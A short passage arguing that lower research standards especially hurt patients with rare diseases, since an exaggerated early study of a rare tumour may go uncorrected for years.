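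Lower standards would also be bad for patients with rare diseases. If a small study of a common cancer exaggerates its results, other teams will probably correct it within a few years. A rare tumour may not be studied again for a decade, and doctors may have to rely on the first study until then.
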